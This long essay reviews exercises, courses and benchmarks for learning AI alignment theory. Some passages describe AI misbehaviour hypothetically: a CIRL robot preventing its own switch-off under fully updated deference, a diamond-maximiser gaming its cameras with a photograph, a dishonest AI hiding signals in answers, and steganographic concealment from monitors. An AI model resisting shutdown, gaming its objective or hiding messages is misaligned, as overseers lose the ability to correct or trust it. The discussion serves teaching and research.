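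Other questions had problems that emerged before anyone could mark an answer. Ngo asked for the strongest argument against the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that neural networks trained in the usual ways can't learn to reason about interventions and counterfactuals. One reader couldn't think of a convincing one and asked for help. Another doubted that Pearl had claimed this, and thought he was complaining that AI researchers weren't interested. A third asked for a better source.

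A reader also suggested an interpretability exercise in which learners would pick a kind of neural network that nobody had examined closely and try to find out what some of its neurons do. Ngo liked the direction but found it too broad, because learners wouldn't know where to start or how much progress they were making. The reader had thought it about as hard as one of Ngo's three-star exercises, entering a prize competition on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about events its overseers can't see. A beginner working alone on ELK would probably also struggle to measure progress.

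### A prediction about insects

In one of the easier exercises, the learner predicts the result of a past experiment and can then check the prediction against what happened. Researchers split insects into groups and repeatedly selected the smaller groups, to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding.

Ngo's description matches an experiment on flour beetles that the biologist Michael Wade published in 1976. In one series, Wade let many small populations breed for 37 days at a time, counted the adults, and used the smallest populations to found the next generation. He selected the largest populations in a second series and kept a third as a control. The two selected series diverged in population size within three or four generations, so selecting groups for small size worked, partly because of cannibalism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, later made the experiment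 familiar to alignment researchers as a story about biologists who hoped for restraint and got beetles that ate eggs and larvae.

Selection inside each group helps to explain this. A beetle that lays fewer eggs makes its group smaller, but its descendants become rarer within the group. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs also makes the group smaller, but it gets a meal and has fewer competitors. An experimenter who counts only adults will select either kind of group. Similarly, developers who train an AI on a measured outcome can get that outcome in a way they would have rejected.

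The popular version is a little too simple to use as an answer key. Wade also found changes in fecundity, development time and body weight, so a learner who predicted that the beetles would produce fewer eggs was partly right. The control populations also fell from over 200 adults to about 50, although nobody was selecting for small size. Wade attributed this to selection among individuals. A fair marker would give most of the credit for the mechanism a learner proposed, so that nobody could get full marks by guessing "cannibalism" just because the question sounded like a trick.

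This is still one of the best items on the list, because learners commit to a prediction before they see the result and can't easily persuade themselves afterwards that they had expected it. A set of twenty such cases would also let them track how often they were right.

### Why doesn't cooperative inverse reinforcement learning solve alignment?

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does. Ngo's two-star exercise is to explain why CIRL doesn't solve the alignment problem.

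The attraction of CIRL is that a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose it considers a plan that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits for the person's decision, and the person knows which kind of plan it is, they will stop the bad one. The expected value is then

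0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

so the robot waits.

The answer that Ngo linked to appears to have been the argument known as the problem of fully updated deference. The robot waits only because it expects to learn something. Suppose it has studied the person so thoroughly that nothing they do, including reaching for the off switch, could change its estimate, which is still 60 to 40. Going ahead is worth 2 and being switched off is worth 0, so the robot does better by stopping the person from using the switch. If its designers made a mistake in how it interprets behaviour, nobody can then correct it. Another of Ngo's questions shows how easy such mistakes are to make. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake, or may hate it and be terrible at acting on their preferences, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which.

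A reader of Ngo's post had great difficulty seeing the relevance of the supplied answer, which made several assumptions about agents and utility functions. The reader couldn't connect these to a reason to expect that an AI trained with CIRL would kill anyone. The reader's own answer was that a CIRL agent can learn only as much as its human overseer can show or tell it. This probably won't be enough for superhuman abilities, so nobody will train a superintelligent AI this way. In the researcher Paul Christiano's breakdown of the alignment problem, CIRL solves only the part about learning from a teacher.

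The rival answer is easier to follow, but hasty. A CIRL robot has to learn what the person wants, and can then work out how to achieve it. A poor chess player, for example, can still make it clear that they want to win. A stronger version would be that people can't give useful evidence about their preferences over things they don't understand, such as a new financial system designed by a superhuman AI.

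The two answers also describe different failures. The supplied answer is that a CIRL agent could be dangerous, while the reader's is that nobody will get a superintelligent one by this method. Both could be true, and "doesn't solve the alignment problem" covers both. A learner who gave either answer and compared it with the other would probably conclude that they had got the exercise wrong. *Updated Deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, a follow-up post from June 2022 that linked back to the exercises, also disputes the argument about deference.

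### Vivek Hebbar's problems

Vivek Hebbar, a mentor in SERI MATS, wrote a shorter and more demanding set in 2022. Applicants who wanted to work with Hebbar and Nate Soares of MIRI in the programme had to answer its questions. MIRI also offered prizes, probably around $5,000 for an excellent submission. The instructions described the problems as "basically research questions" and said that good answers would be valuable as research.

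In the first problem, applicants choose an alignment proposal, such as debate between AIs, and a specific task for the AI, such as guarding a diamond in a vault against robbers and drones. They describe the training process as concretely as possible. They then choose two or three arguments from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. For each argument, they write about 250 words on what it means for this proposal, whether it is valid, and what loopholes it has. Finally, they suggest a way around one of the arguments and say whether they think it would work.

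In the second problem, the applicant has to describe a scheme, ideally with detailed pseudocode, for an AI that would maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. This removes two of the usual difficulties, since the applicant has a computer with unlimited speed and memory and the AI doesn't have to pursue human values.

A natural first attempt is to run every possible program and keep those that reproduce what the AI's cameras have recorded so far, giving shorter programs more weight. The AI then chooses the actions that lead to the most diamond in the worlds these programs describe. But the programs only predict camera images, and no part of their code is labelled "diamond". If the designer counts the diamonds that appear on camera, the AI can score well by holding up a photograph of diamonds. If the designer defines diamond as carbon atoms in a certain lattice, the designer needs a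 procedure for finding carbon atoms in any program that might describe the universe, including programs based on undiscovered physics. The scheme also treats the computer as if it were outside the world, so the AI may predict no harm from turning its own hardware into diamond.

Nobody has an accepted solution to this problem, but a marker can still usefully assess an attempt, because finding a flaw in a scheme is much easier than designing a scheme without flaws. It gets easier still as the scheme gets more concrete. Hebbar's instructions required applicants to write down every difficulty they noticed, imagine that they had run their scheme and it had failed, explain how it failed, and submit their failed ideas too. An applicant who found the photograph problem but no way around it could still have submitted that finding.

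The other two problems are closer to ordinary coursework. One is to summarise a long piece of alignment research, using at most 100 words for the main idea and another 100 for what has to be true for it to work. The other is to analyse a single point from Yudkowsky's case for pessimism or from published responses to it. Both were optional, but applicants had to attempt either the diamond problem or most of the first problem.

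Someone who reposted the problems on the Effective Altruism Forum thought more people should try them. They were impressed that the problems got people to focus on core issues, come up with their own ideas, and notice and express their confusions, all with a fair amount of guidance. Learners can get these benefits from doing the work, without a marker, which gives the problems an advantage over an open problem stated in one line. But doing the work unmarked doesn't help someone who is confidently wrong, and a learner can tell very little from a training programme's acceptance or rejection about which step of an argument failed.

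Sample answers would help. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, a 2022 competition, shows what they could look like, although Ought wanted them for developing AI research tools. Contributors had to supply two to twenty examples of each task, with good responses. In one of Ought's own examples, a researcher wants a new idea for ELK, and the response is to train the AI to answer questions in a way that informs people about the world. The researcher then asks how this could fail. If asked whether the dark side of the moon is hotter or cooler than average right now, which the human can't check, a dishonest AI could use its answer to reveal whether one of its own neurons is active. That answer would also be informative. A beginner who had read ten such exchanges would know what a good objection looks like, much as physics students, in Kuhn's account, learn from solved problems.

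### Do experienced researchers agree?

Sample answers and marks are only as good as the judgment of whoever provides them. If experts disagree about what good work is, a learner's mark depends mostly on who gives it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree while building a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 prompts. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them read the proposals for each prompt, gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher), and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

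Two people who have just talked for an hour will sound more alike, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Random choices would match half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels together | 53% | 49% |

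Discussion did not improve the researchers' agreement overall. Their judgments agreed clearly more often than chance only where they still felt strongly after discussion, which was in less than a fifth of the comparisons. Having two tutors discuss every essay in a course would therefore not produce a reliable mark for each one, but it might show which marks to trust.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt, and in 9% one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful teacher could remove most of these causes, but the larger ones would remain. Researchers disagreed about what an experiment would find or how future AIs would behave (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility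 differently (21%).

The researchers who rated the proposals spent about six minutes reading each one and four discussing it. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The researchers also sometimes rated proposals outside their own area. A teacher marking a question they have set for three years should judge the answers more reliably.

### What the 77% measures

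For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with the researcher's preference as the correct answer for each. They estimate that human experts agree with these answers 77% of the time.

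No expert sat the test, and Baig and colleagues calculated the 77% from scores given to individual proposals. Suppose the researcher who set the answer gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. The two proposals often belong to different prompts, so no one else may have scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for A from someone who had rated it without discussing it with that researcher, and did the same for B. Scores of 3 for A and 2 for B would count as agreement, and the reverse as disagreement. They excluded ties, which left 85 pairs, of which 77% agreed.

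The estimate could be too low, because one rater's 3 may be another's 4. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures cover only pairs that somebody already considered clear-cut. The result also depends on which pairs were removed to limit repeats, and other ways of choosing them gave between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the key reflects that person's taste more than a consensus of ten.

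This is moderately encouraging for marking. When an experienced researcher is sure that one proposal is much better than another, colleagues usually agree, so a learner should take that judgment seriously. But the same numbers give little support for telling a learner that an answer deserves a 3 rather than a 4.

An AI that could mark such work would spare experts a lot of reading, but the models did poorly. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of pairs, and the others scored within the range expected from guessing. A reader objected that the people had been allowed to discuss their answers and the models hadn't. *TASTE*'s team conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

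Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes scores on the benchmark as declining over time to below chance once a shortcut is removed, especially for OpenAI's models. Guessing would score about 50%, so a model that reliably scored lower would have to prefer the proposals that the researchers liked less. Mowshowitz suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy, in which case the answers are a matter of opinion. With only 92 pairs, though, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so a result slightly below 50% could easily be due to chance.

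All the proposals in *TASTE* are for experiments, which somebody could in principle run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does run experiments, so it doesn't need expert opinion to score them. Human experts and AI models each design a series of experiments on a fixed machine learning problem, a separate AI writes the code, and the designers are scored on the results. Someone who reaches an expert's result with half the computing power counts as having twice the taste. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempts. Markers can't use this method on an essay about CIRL or diamonds, because it has no experimental results to score.

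Training programmes have to judge applicants in the meantime. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS offered applicants to its experimental streams a "research taste" exercise in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. About 394 of roughly 600 applicants took it. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, each of them got a score and a label, from "Exceeds expectations" to "Below", with a separate label for those who had misused AI tools.

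### Marking one objection at a time

People may disagree about a research proposal partly because it can be good or bad in many ways at once. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains expert ratings of 951 critiques, each much smaller than a proposal and aimed at a short stated position. The critiques cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects where nobody can look up the right conclusion. The raters judged how central the point under attack was to the position and how successfully the critique attacked it. They also scored correctness, clarity and irrelevant material, and gave an overall score between 0 and 1.

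One of the positions is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral obligation:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks that there are no moral obligations at all could accept it. Another critique is that the "ought" enters through premise 2, because to call all her beliefs true is to endorse her moral beliefs as well. This one got 0.95, 1 and 1. The raters didn't need to agree about whether facts can ever establish obligations. (Claude Opus 4 fell for the bad critique and gave it 0.9 for strength.)

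Raters can also agree closely in less clear-cut cases. Four raters gave overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 to a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. But these are only two examples, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and more than 400 of them were rated by only one person.

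Ngo's question about CIRL would be easier to mark in this form. A teacher could give learners the position "CIRL makes an AI safe, because a robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off" and ask for one critique. The argument about deference would score well, since it attacks the reason given. The reader's rival answer would score low on centrality, because the position isn't about whether anyone could train a superintelligent AI this way. If the position were "CIRL is how we will build a safe superintelligence", the rival answer would be as central as the argument about deference, and the marker would have to decide how strong it is.

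## Which courses have set problem sheets in alignment theory?

People who attempt Garrabrant's or Ngo's problems on their own may have nobody to read their answers. A course gives them a teacher, a timetable and a cohort working on the same problems in the same week. Its organisers can also choose the participants, which helps them judge how hard to make the problems.

### Learning theory in six weeks

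In early 2025, Gergely and Kōshin advertised a six-week online course in what they called mathematical AI alignment. Gergely was from ALTER, a nonprofit, and Kōshin from the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training centre. Gergely, the lecturer, had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked for two years with Vanessa Kosoy on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda, which uses the mathematics of learning to study agents.

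The idea for the course came from a set of questions Gergely prepared for a 2024 AI safety workshop. The two organisers wanted to teach everything people would need to answer those questions, up to the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. This would have taken a long time, so they began with a trial that covered only the first topics.

Each week had a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and a problem set that took about two hours. Half of the 24 hours went to exercises because the organisers had found that problem sets were what got people to use the material.

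One of the topics was sample complexity, which is how many examples a learner needs. Suppose a program has a thousand candidate rules for recognising spam, at least one of which is always right, and it discards every rule that gets a labelled email wrong. A rule that is wrong about at least 10% of emails survives m random examples with probability at most 0.9ᵐ. The chance that any such rule survives is at most

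1000 × 0.9ᵐ

This drops below 5% at m = 94. After 94 emails, we can be 95% confident that every remaining rule is right more than 90% of the time.

The course required the mathematical dexterity of a mathematics graduate, but not a degree or much specialised knowledge. Applicants submitted solutions to two entry questions, one fairly straightforward and one hard. The organisers used the answers to choose people of similar ability and to set the level of the course. Participants paid $200 and got back $25 for each week they attended and $50 for finishing, so the course was free for anyone who completed it. The sessions were due to run from the week of 17 March to the week of 21 April. Nobody seems to have published an account of how the participants did.

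### The infra-Bayesian exercises

The spam calculation depends on one of the thousand rules being right. An agent in the real world can't count on this, because the world is more complicated than any hypothesis it can consider. Others may also predict what the agent will do and treat it accordingly. The host of AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, described infra-Bayesianism as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for these two situations. Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel.

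An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability for each event, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of probability distributions and rates each option by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains has a worst-case value of 20p, and one that pays £1 if it stays dry has a worst-case value of 40p. Half of each ticket pays 50p whatever the weather, which is more than the 30p average of the two values. A mixture like this is never worth less than the average of the options' separate values. A function with this property is called concave.

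*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) leads the reader through inventing most of the basic theory. Appel, who posts on LessWrong as Diffractor, modelled the sheet on Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises after hearing that the existing posts were interesting but formidable. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen then added definitions, commentary and proof sketches, and several people tested the problems.

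The first problem is about affine functions, which here means functions that respect mixtures:

f(px + (1 − p)y) = p·f(x) + (1 − p)·f(y), for every p from 0 to 1

The learner has to show that every such function is a linear function plus a constant. The natural candidate for the linear part is g(x) = f(x) − f(0), which also preserves mixtures and has g(0) = 0.

1. Setting y = 0 gives g(px) = p·g(x) for p between 0 and 1.
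2. For a number c above 1, applying step 1 to the point cx with p = 1/c gives g(x) = g(cx)/c, so g(cx) = c·g(x).
3. The midpoint of x and y is an equal mixture of the two, so g((x + y)/2) = (g(x) + g(y))/2. By step 2, doubling both sides gives g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).
4. Setting y = −x in step 3 gives g(−x) = −g(x), which takes care of negative multiples.

A reader posted a solution with the same strategy in the comments under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*. The solution leaves out step 4 and has an easily fixed slip in step 3, where the reader writes f instead of g and concludes that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). This is false for f(x) = x + 1, since f(5) is 6 but f(2) + f(3) is 7.

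In the second problem, the learner shows that a concave function of one variable is the lower boundary of all the affine functions that lie above it. Later problems apply the same idea to ways of valuing bets. The learner considers a valuation that is concave, never falls when the payoffs rise, never changes by more than the payoffs do, and gives a bet that pays nothing a value of at least zero. Any such valuation is the minimum of a set of affine valuations, each made up of a measure (weights on the possible outcomes, which needn't add up to 1) and a constant. For the two weather tickets, two measures are enough, one with a 20% chance of rain and one with 60%. The learner therefore derives the worst-case rule, which surprised the reader who posted the solutions: "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

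Learners have more help with this sheet than with Garrabrant's sets. There are proof sketches, a video series by Parker and Garrod, and complete solutions that another reader published on a blog. One commenter worried that people without a mathematical background might get stuck, or think they had proved something when they hadn't, and suggested pointing them to a guide on writing proofs. Diffractor conceded that the first sheet is rather distant from much of the later work in infra-Bayesianism. The sheet contains nothing about agents or environments that predict them, so learners have to take its connection to that work on trust, as with the fixed-point exercises.

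### A month in London

The Iliad Intensive has far more teaching time than the ALTER course. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, ran the first Intensive in London in April 2026. It lasted four weeks, five days a week, from 10am to 6pm. Excluding breaks, that was about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or 130 hours in total. Students received $5,000 for travel and housing.

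Iliad chose 16 people from 40 applicants, looking mainly for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The requirements may have been less strict than this suggests. One prospective applicant had taken university courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. The organisers replied that this background would probably have been enough for the April cohort, though later cohorts might be more competitive.

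The days had no fixed structure and no standard split between exercises and lectures. The organisers tried lectures, reading sessions, discussions in large and small groups, and mathematics or coding done alone or in pairs. Their early impression was that students liked exercises, coding and a variety of activities.

*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) contains lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises written for the course by about 20 contributors. The mathematical exercises come with solutions, which Chen insists on and Garrabrant left to the comments. The materials are divided into five clusters with a total of 19 modules, each meant for one day. Every module has learning outcomes, prerequisites and a shorter route for people with less time, and some explain how teachers used them in April.

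| Cluster | Modules | Examples of what learners study or do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | When human choices reveal what people want |
| Learning | 5 | How to measure which training examples caused a behaviour |
| Abstractions, representations and interpretability | 4 | Building part of a language model and examining its internal workings |
| Agency | 4 | Proofs about ideal agents and reinforcement learning |
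| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | What a judge can verify by watching two AIs debate |

The module on reward learning asks when people's choices between two outputs of an AI reveal which one is really better. Its positive answer assumes that people are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they usually choose the better output and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. If R(A) and R(B) are the values of the two outputs, a person chooses A with probability

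1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The formula then gives a difference of about 1 between A and B and about 2 between B and C. The difference between A and C must be about 3, so people should prefer A to C about 95% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, they aren't Boltzmann-rational, at least on this scale.

Even consistent choices can mislead. People who can't follow two long computer programs may reliably choose the tidier one, and the formula will then assign a high value to tidiness. The module covers such limited competence and assistance games, the family of models that includes CIRL. The module is a better start for a beginner than Ngo's bare question about why CIRL doesn't solve alignment, because the learner first proves what the method achieves under ideal conditions and can then ask which condition fails.

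The debate module also teaches a proof together with its practical limits. Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, too many for a human judge to check. One AI states what the result was halfway through. The other says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to a single step, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and the judge checks only that step. This may not work for real arguments, because an honest AI may be sure that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. The module also covers this problem, known as obfuscated arguments.

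In the module on steganography, or hiding messages in innocent-looking text, students study a proof that perfect concealment needs at least as much secret randomness as the message contains information. Suppose an AI wants to send one of four messages and shares a one-bit key with the receiver. Each text can stand for at most two messages, one for each value of the key. Anyone who reads the text and knows the method can therefore rule out at least two of the four, which a two-bit key would prevent.

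### Reinforcement learning on paper or in code

On the reinforcement learning day, the April students could choose between a theoretical problem sheet and ARENA's introductory day on the subject. Both include policy iteration, which finds the best plan by repeatedly improving an initial one.

For example, suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a hall. A step in the kitchen earns 1 and takes the robot to the hall. In the hall it can stay and earn 0.2, or return to the kitchen and earn nothing. A reward counts half as much for each step of delay. If the robot always stays in the hall, the values k of being in the kitchen and h of being in the hall satisfy

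k = 1 + h/2 and h = 0.2 + h/2

so h = 0.4 and k = 1.2. But going back to the kitchen would be worth 1.2/2 = 0.6, which is better than 0.4, so the robot changes its plan. The second equation is now h = k/2, which gives k = 4/3 and h = 2/3. Staying in the hall for one step would now be worth only 0.2 + 1/3, or about 0.53, so no further change helps and the plan is optimal.

The theoretical sheet has students prove that this process always converges and how fast. They also derive a general solution to equations of this kind, which are called Bellman equations. Banach's theorem from Garrabrant's third set applies directly here, a rare chance for learners who have done the fixed-point exercises to use one of the theorems on an agent. Each time we put guesses for k and h into the right-hand sides, the errors shrink by at least half, so the update is a contraction and the equations have exactly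 one solution.

Iliad describes the Intensive as similar to ARENA but with more mathematics and less coding. On ARENA's reinforcement learning day, students write policy iteration and two other learning methods in Python and run them on small grid worlds. Running the code soon shows them whether it works, whereas a student proving that policy iteration converges needs a solution or a teacher to find a gap in the argument. The two courses overlap most in machine learning, including transformers (the networks behind current language models), interpretability and reinforcement learning. The Intensive covers the engineering quickly, with one day that goes from training loops to the stages of building a language model. It spends much of the remaining time on subjects that an alignment engineer can mostly do without, such as ideal agents, logical induction and the theory of when two minds will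 form the same abstractions. ARENA offers more practice for someone who wants to run experiments on language models, while the Intensive suits someone who wants to know what a theory of agents might look like.

### An agent that considers every environment

The module on idealised agency starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The exercises closely follow the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* and build up to three results about how well such an agent learns.

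The first is that the agent's predictions converge to the truth for the actions it actually takes. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the true environment is deterministic and starts with a weight of 1/1000. After each observation, Bayes' rule divides this weight by the probability the agent gave to what it saw. That probability is at most 1, so the weight never falls. If the probability was ½ or less, the weight at least doubles. Ten doublings would take it above 1, which is impossible, so the agent can give a probability of ½ or less to what it sees at most nine times.

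The words "for the actions it actually takes" are important. Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes each day for 100 days. It knows that the left box always contains 0.5. It thinks there is a 40% chance that the right box always contains 1, and a 60% chance that opening it destroys both boxes. Opening only the left box yields 50, while opening only the right box has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40. So the agent always opens the left box. Its predictions about that box are perfect, but it never finds out whether the right one was better.

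Now suppose the danger is only that the right box is empty. Trying it on the first day then has an expected value of

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 99 × 0.5 = 69.7

so the agent tries it and learns the answer. The module's last result on AIXI is that it learns to perform well in environments where learning is possible. The example with the destroyed boxes shows why the theorem needs that condition.

Courses have long set problems of this sort as homework. In Hutter's course *Universal Artificial Intelligence* at the University of Helsinki, students had to collect 128 points from exercises rated from 0 to 35 for difficulty. The points doubled with every five steps on the scale, so one of the hardest exercises was worth as much as 128 of the easiest. Students were expected to need 15 to 30 hours, and innovative ideas were valued even if they didn't fully solve a problem. The Iliad module has a single day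 for AIXI and a second part on preferences, which is enough time to follow the main proofs but probably not to find many of them without help.

### The coherence argument

The next day's module, on agent foundations, is even more crowded, covering coherence arguments, Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates for trusting successors, tiling agents, logical induction, two decision theories and the thermodynamics of optimisation. That leaves about an hour for each topic. It still offers more than some introductory courses. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*, also on agent foundations, lists an hour and 40 minutes of resources, including introductions to AIXI and logical induction.

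The materials introduce coherence with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has A, it will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but has lost three pennies. The materials conclude that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had consistent preferences that a utility function can represent. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for better outcomes.

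A reader who had written an earlier post against this conclusion was surprised that the materials included it without mentioning the debate. The reader admitted bias but thought the debate had mostly gone their way, and pointed out that Kosoy had called this form of the argument a "weak man", meaning a weak version of a position that has better defences.

The gap is the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Suppose someone prefers a job in Leeds at £41,000 to the same job at £40,000, but has no preference between either of these and a job in Lisbon. They may be willing to swap the better Leeds job for Lisbon, and in other circumstances to swap Lisbon for the worse Leeds job. No utility function for the three jobs allows both swaps, because the worse Leeds job would need a utility at least as high as the better one's. Someone who made both swaps in a row would lose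 £1,000 a year. But they can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up, so after leaving the better Leeds job for Lisbon, they would refuse the worse one.

The objection therefore succeeds against the argument as stated. It also matters in practice because one proposal for keeping AI agents safe is to give them incomplete preferences of this kind. Such an agent would prefer one course of events to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off. The proposal could not work if every competent agent had to have a utility function covering all outcomes.

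Another commenter agreed with the objection but thought people find coherence arguments convincing for a different reason. In many real tasks, the measure of success ranks every outcome, as when a company prefers more profit to less. The commenter asked for concrete examples of how agents with incomplete preferences could do such tasks well and still let people shut them down. The request is fair because avoiding losses is a much lower standard than being useful.

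The course already contained what students needed to find the gap. The second part of the idealised agency module sets out which axioms guarantee a utility function and what happens without each of them. It also briefly distinguishes these results from stronger claims about which agents will survive or avoid losses. Finding the hidden axiom in the coherence argument would make a good exercise because it has a definite answer and gives students practice in judging a formal assumption as well as reasoning from one.

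### Feedback from the April cohort

According to Lang and colleagues, participants in the first Intensive liked it overall, recommended it to others and mostly thought it offered something hard to find elsewhere. The organisers also reported that the teaching wasn't consistently as good as they wanted and that the choice of topics didn't convince every participant. Both complaints are plausible for a new course with around 20 contributors and a new subject almost every day. The favourable summary is weaker evidence, because it comes from the organisers, who also selected the testimonials, and it covers what 16 people thought of the course rather than what they could do afterwards.

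Someone involved with Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, soon put the course materials on the reading list for its newest fellowship and reported that people really liked them.

Iliad planned to add, remove and change modules, and scheduled five more Intensives for 2026. The June course was in London. Iliad's *Announcing*, a post advertising the later programmes, lists courses in Berkeley in August and October and in London in September and November. Selection for these is based on "estimated mathematical strength". The August course was a week shorter than the others but had the same emphasis on broad coverage, which left students even less time to work on each problem before seeing the solution.

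## Who did the exercises, and what did they gain?

Courses keep lists of their students, but nobody kept one for people who did the exercises on their own, so most of the public record consists of comments under the posts. The comments undercount users because they leave out anyone who didn't post, whether that person solved all 36 fixed-point problems or gave up at the second. They probably also make the exercises look better than they are, since people would rather post a proof they are pleased with than their failed attempts.

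The first users were participants in AISFP. Garrabrant thanked "many" of them for testing the problems, but didn't say how many did so or how far they got. No MIRIx group seems to have published an account of working through the sets.

### How far solvers got

LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems* (2020), a page that collects posts on the subject, lists 51 comments for the topological set, 25 for the diagonal set and 12 for the iteration set. Garrabrant published all three within a week and told readers they could do them in any order. The last set is no harder than the first, so the decline was probably due more to waning attention than to difficulty.

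The number of comments is a poor measure of how many people solved the exercises. The comments under the diagonal set include requests for clarification, corrections, and a block of apparently machine-generated gibberish. About nine people posted real answers there, compared with seven or eight for the iteration set and probably a dozen or more for the topological set. Several people posted under more than one set, so roughly twenty people posted answers across all three.

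In the iteration set, we can see where they stopped:

| Problems | Subject | People who posted a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Contractions and Banach's theorem | 5 or 6 for each |
| 4 | Gradient descent | 1 |
| 5 | Markov chains | 1 |
| 6 | Finite ordered sets | 6 |
| 7–8 | Infinite chains and the Knaster–Tarski theorem | 4 for each |
| 9–10 | The Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem | 2 or 3 for each |

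Garrabrant had told readers that problems 1–5 and 6–10 were separate sequences, and most solvers left the first one after problem 3. One wrote "TODO" beside problems 4 and 5. Another commented under *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises* that the second half had shown them how much more comfortable they were with abstract exercises than with the kind of analysis needed for problem 4. The two problems most people skipped are the two applications, including gradient descent, which is the closest the whole sequence comes to machine learning.

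The only posted solution to the gradient descent problem is wrong, and nobody pointed this out. The problem asks for a proof that a small enough step is a contraction, but the solver tries to prove it for a step equal to the full slope. For f(x) = 5x², the slope is 10x, so a full step takes x to −9x, and starting from 1 gives 1, −9, 81, and so on. A step of 0.05 times the slope would have taken x to x/2.

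The programming problems were the most popular in the diagonal set. Six people wrote a quine, and one of them, who used Java, called it "incredibly fun to do". Only two people proved Löb's theorem, which matters far more to agent foundations than quines do, and only one posted a proof of Gödel's second theorem.

Solvers of the topological set posted at least six different proofs of problem 4, the two-dimensional Sperner's lemma. They were less keen on the problems after it. One asked for a hint on problem 9, the same lemma in any number of dimensions, because learning the necessary geometry seemed a long detour from mathematics useful for AI risk. Another solved part of problem 12, the approximation step for Kakutani's theorem. For a graph with a single vertical segment, this solver followed the graph almost to the segment, went down to its lower end, climbed to its upper end and rejoined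 the graph on the other side. The method also works for any finite number of segments, but the solver did not get past the case of infinitely many, which a closed graph can have.

### Correct answers that missed the point

Some solvers completed the exercise without learning what it was meant to teach. In the third diagonal problem, g covers every function from S to T, and the learner must use the earlier proof to describe a fixed point of f. Two people answered under *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises* that T can have only one element, so that element is the fixed point. This is true of plain sets, but it bypasses the formula g(s′)(s′), which is the part that carries over to programs and continuous functions.

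The quine problem has a similar loophole. One reader observed that the empty program already prints its own source, then offered a "nontrivial" alternative that opens its own file and prints the contents. The output is correct, but the program never has to construct its own text, which was the purpose of the exercise.

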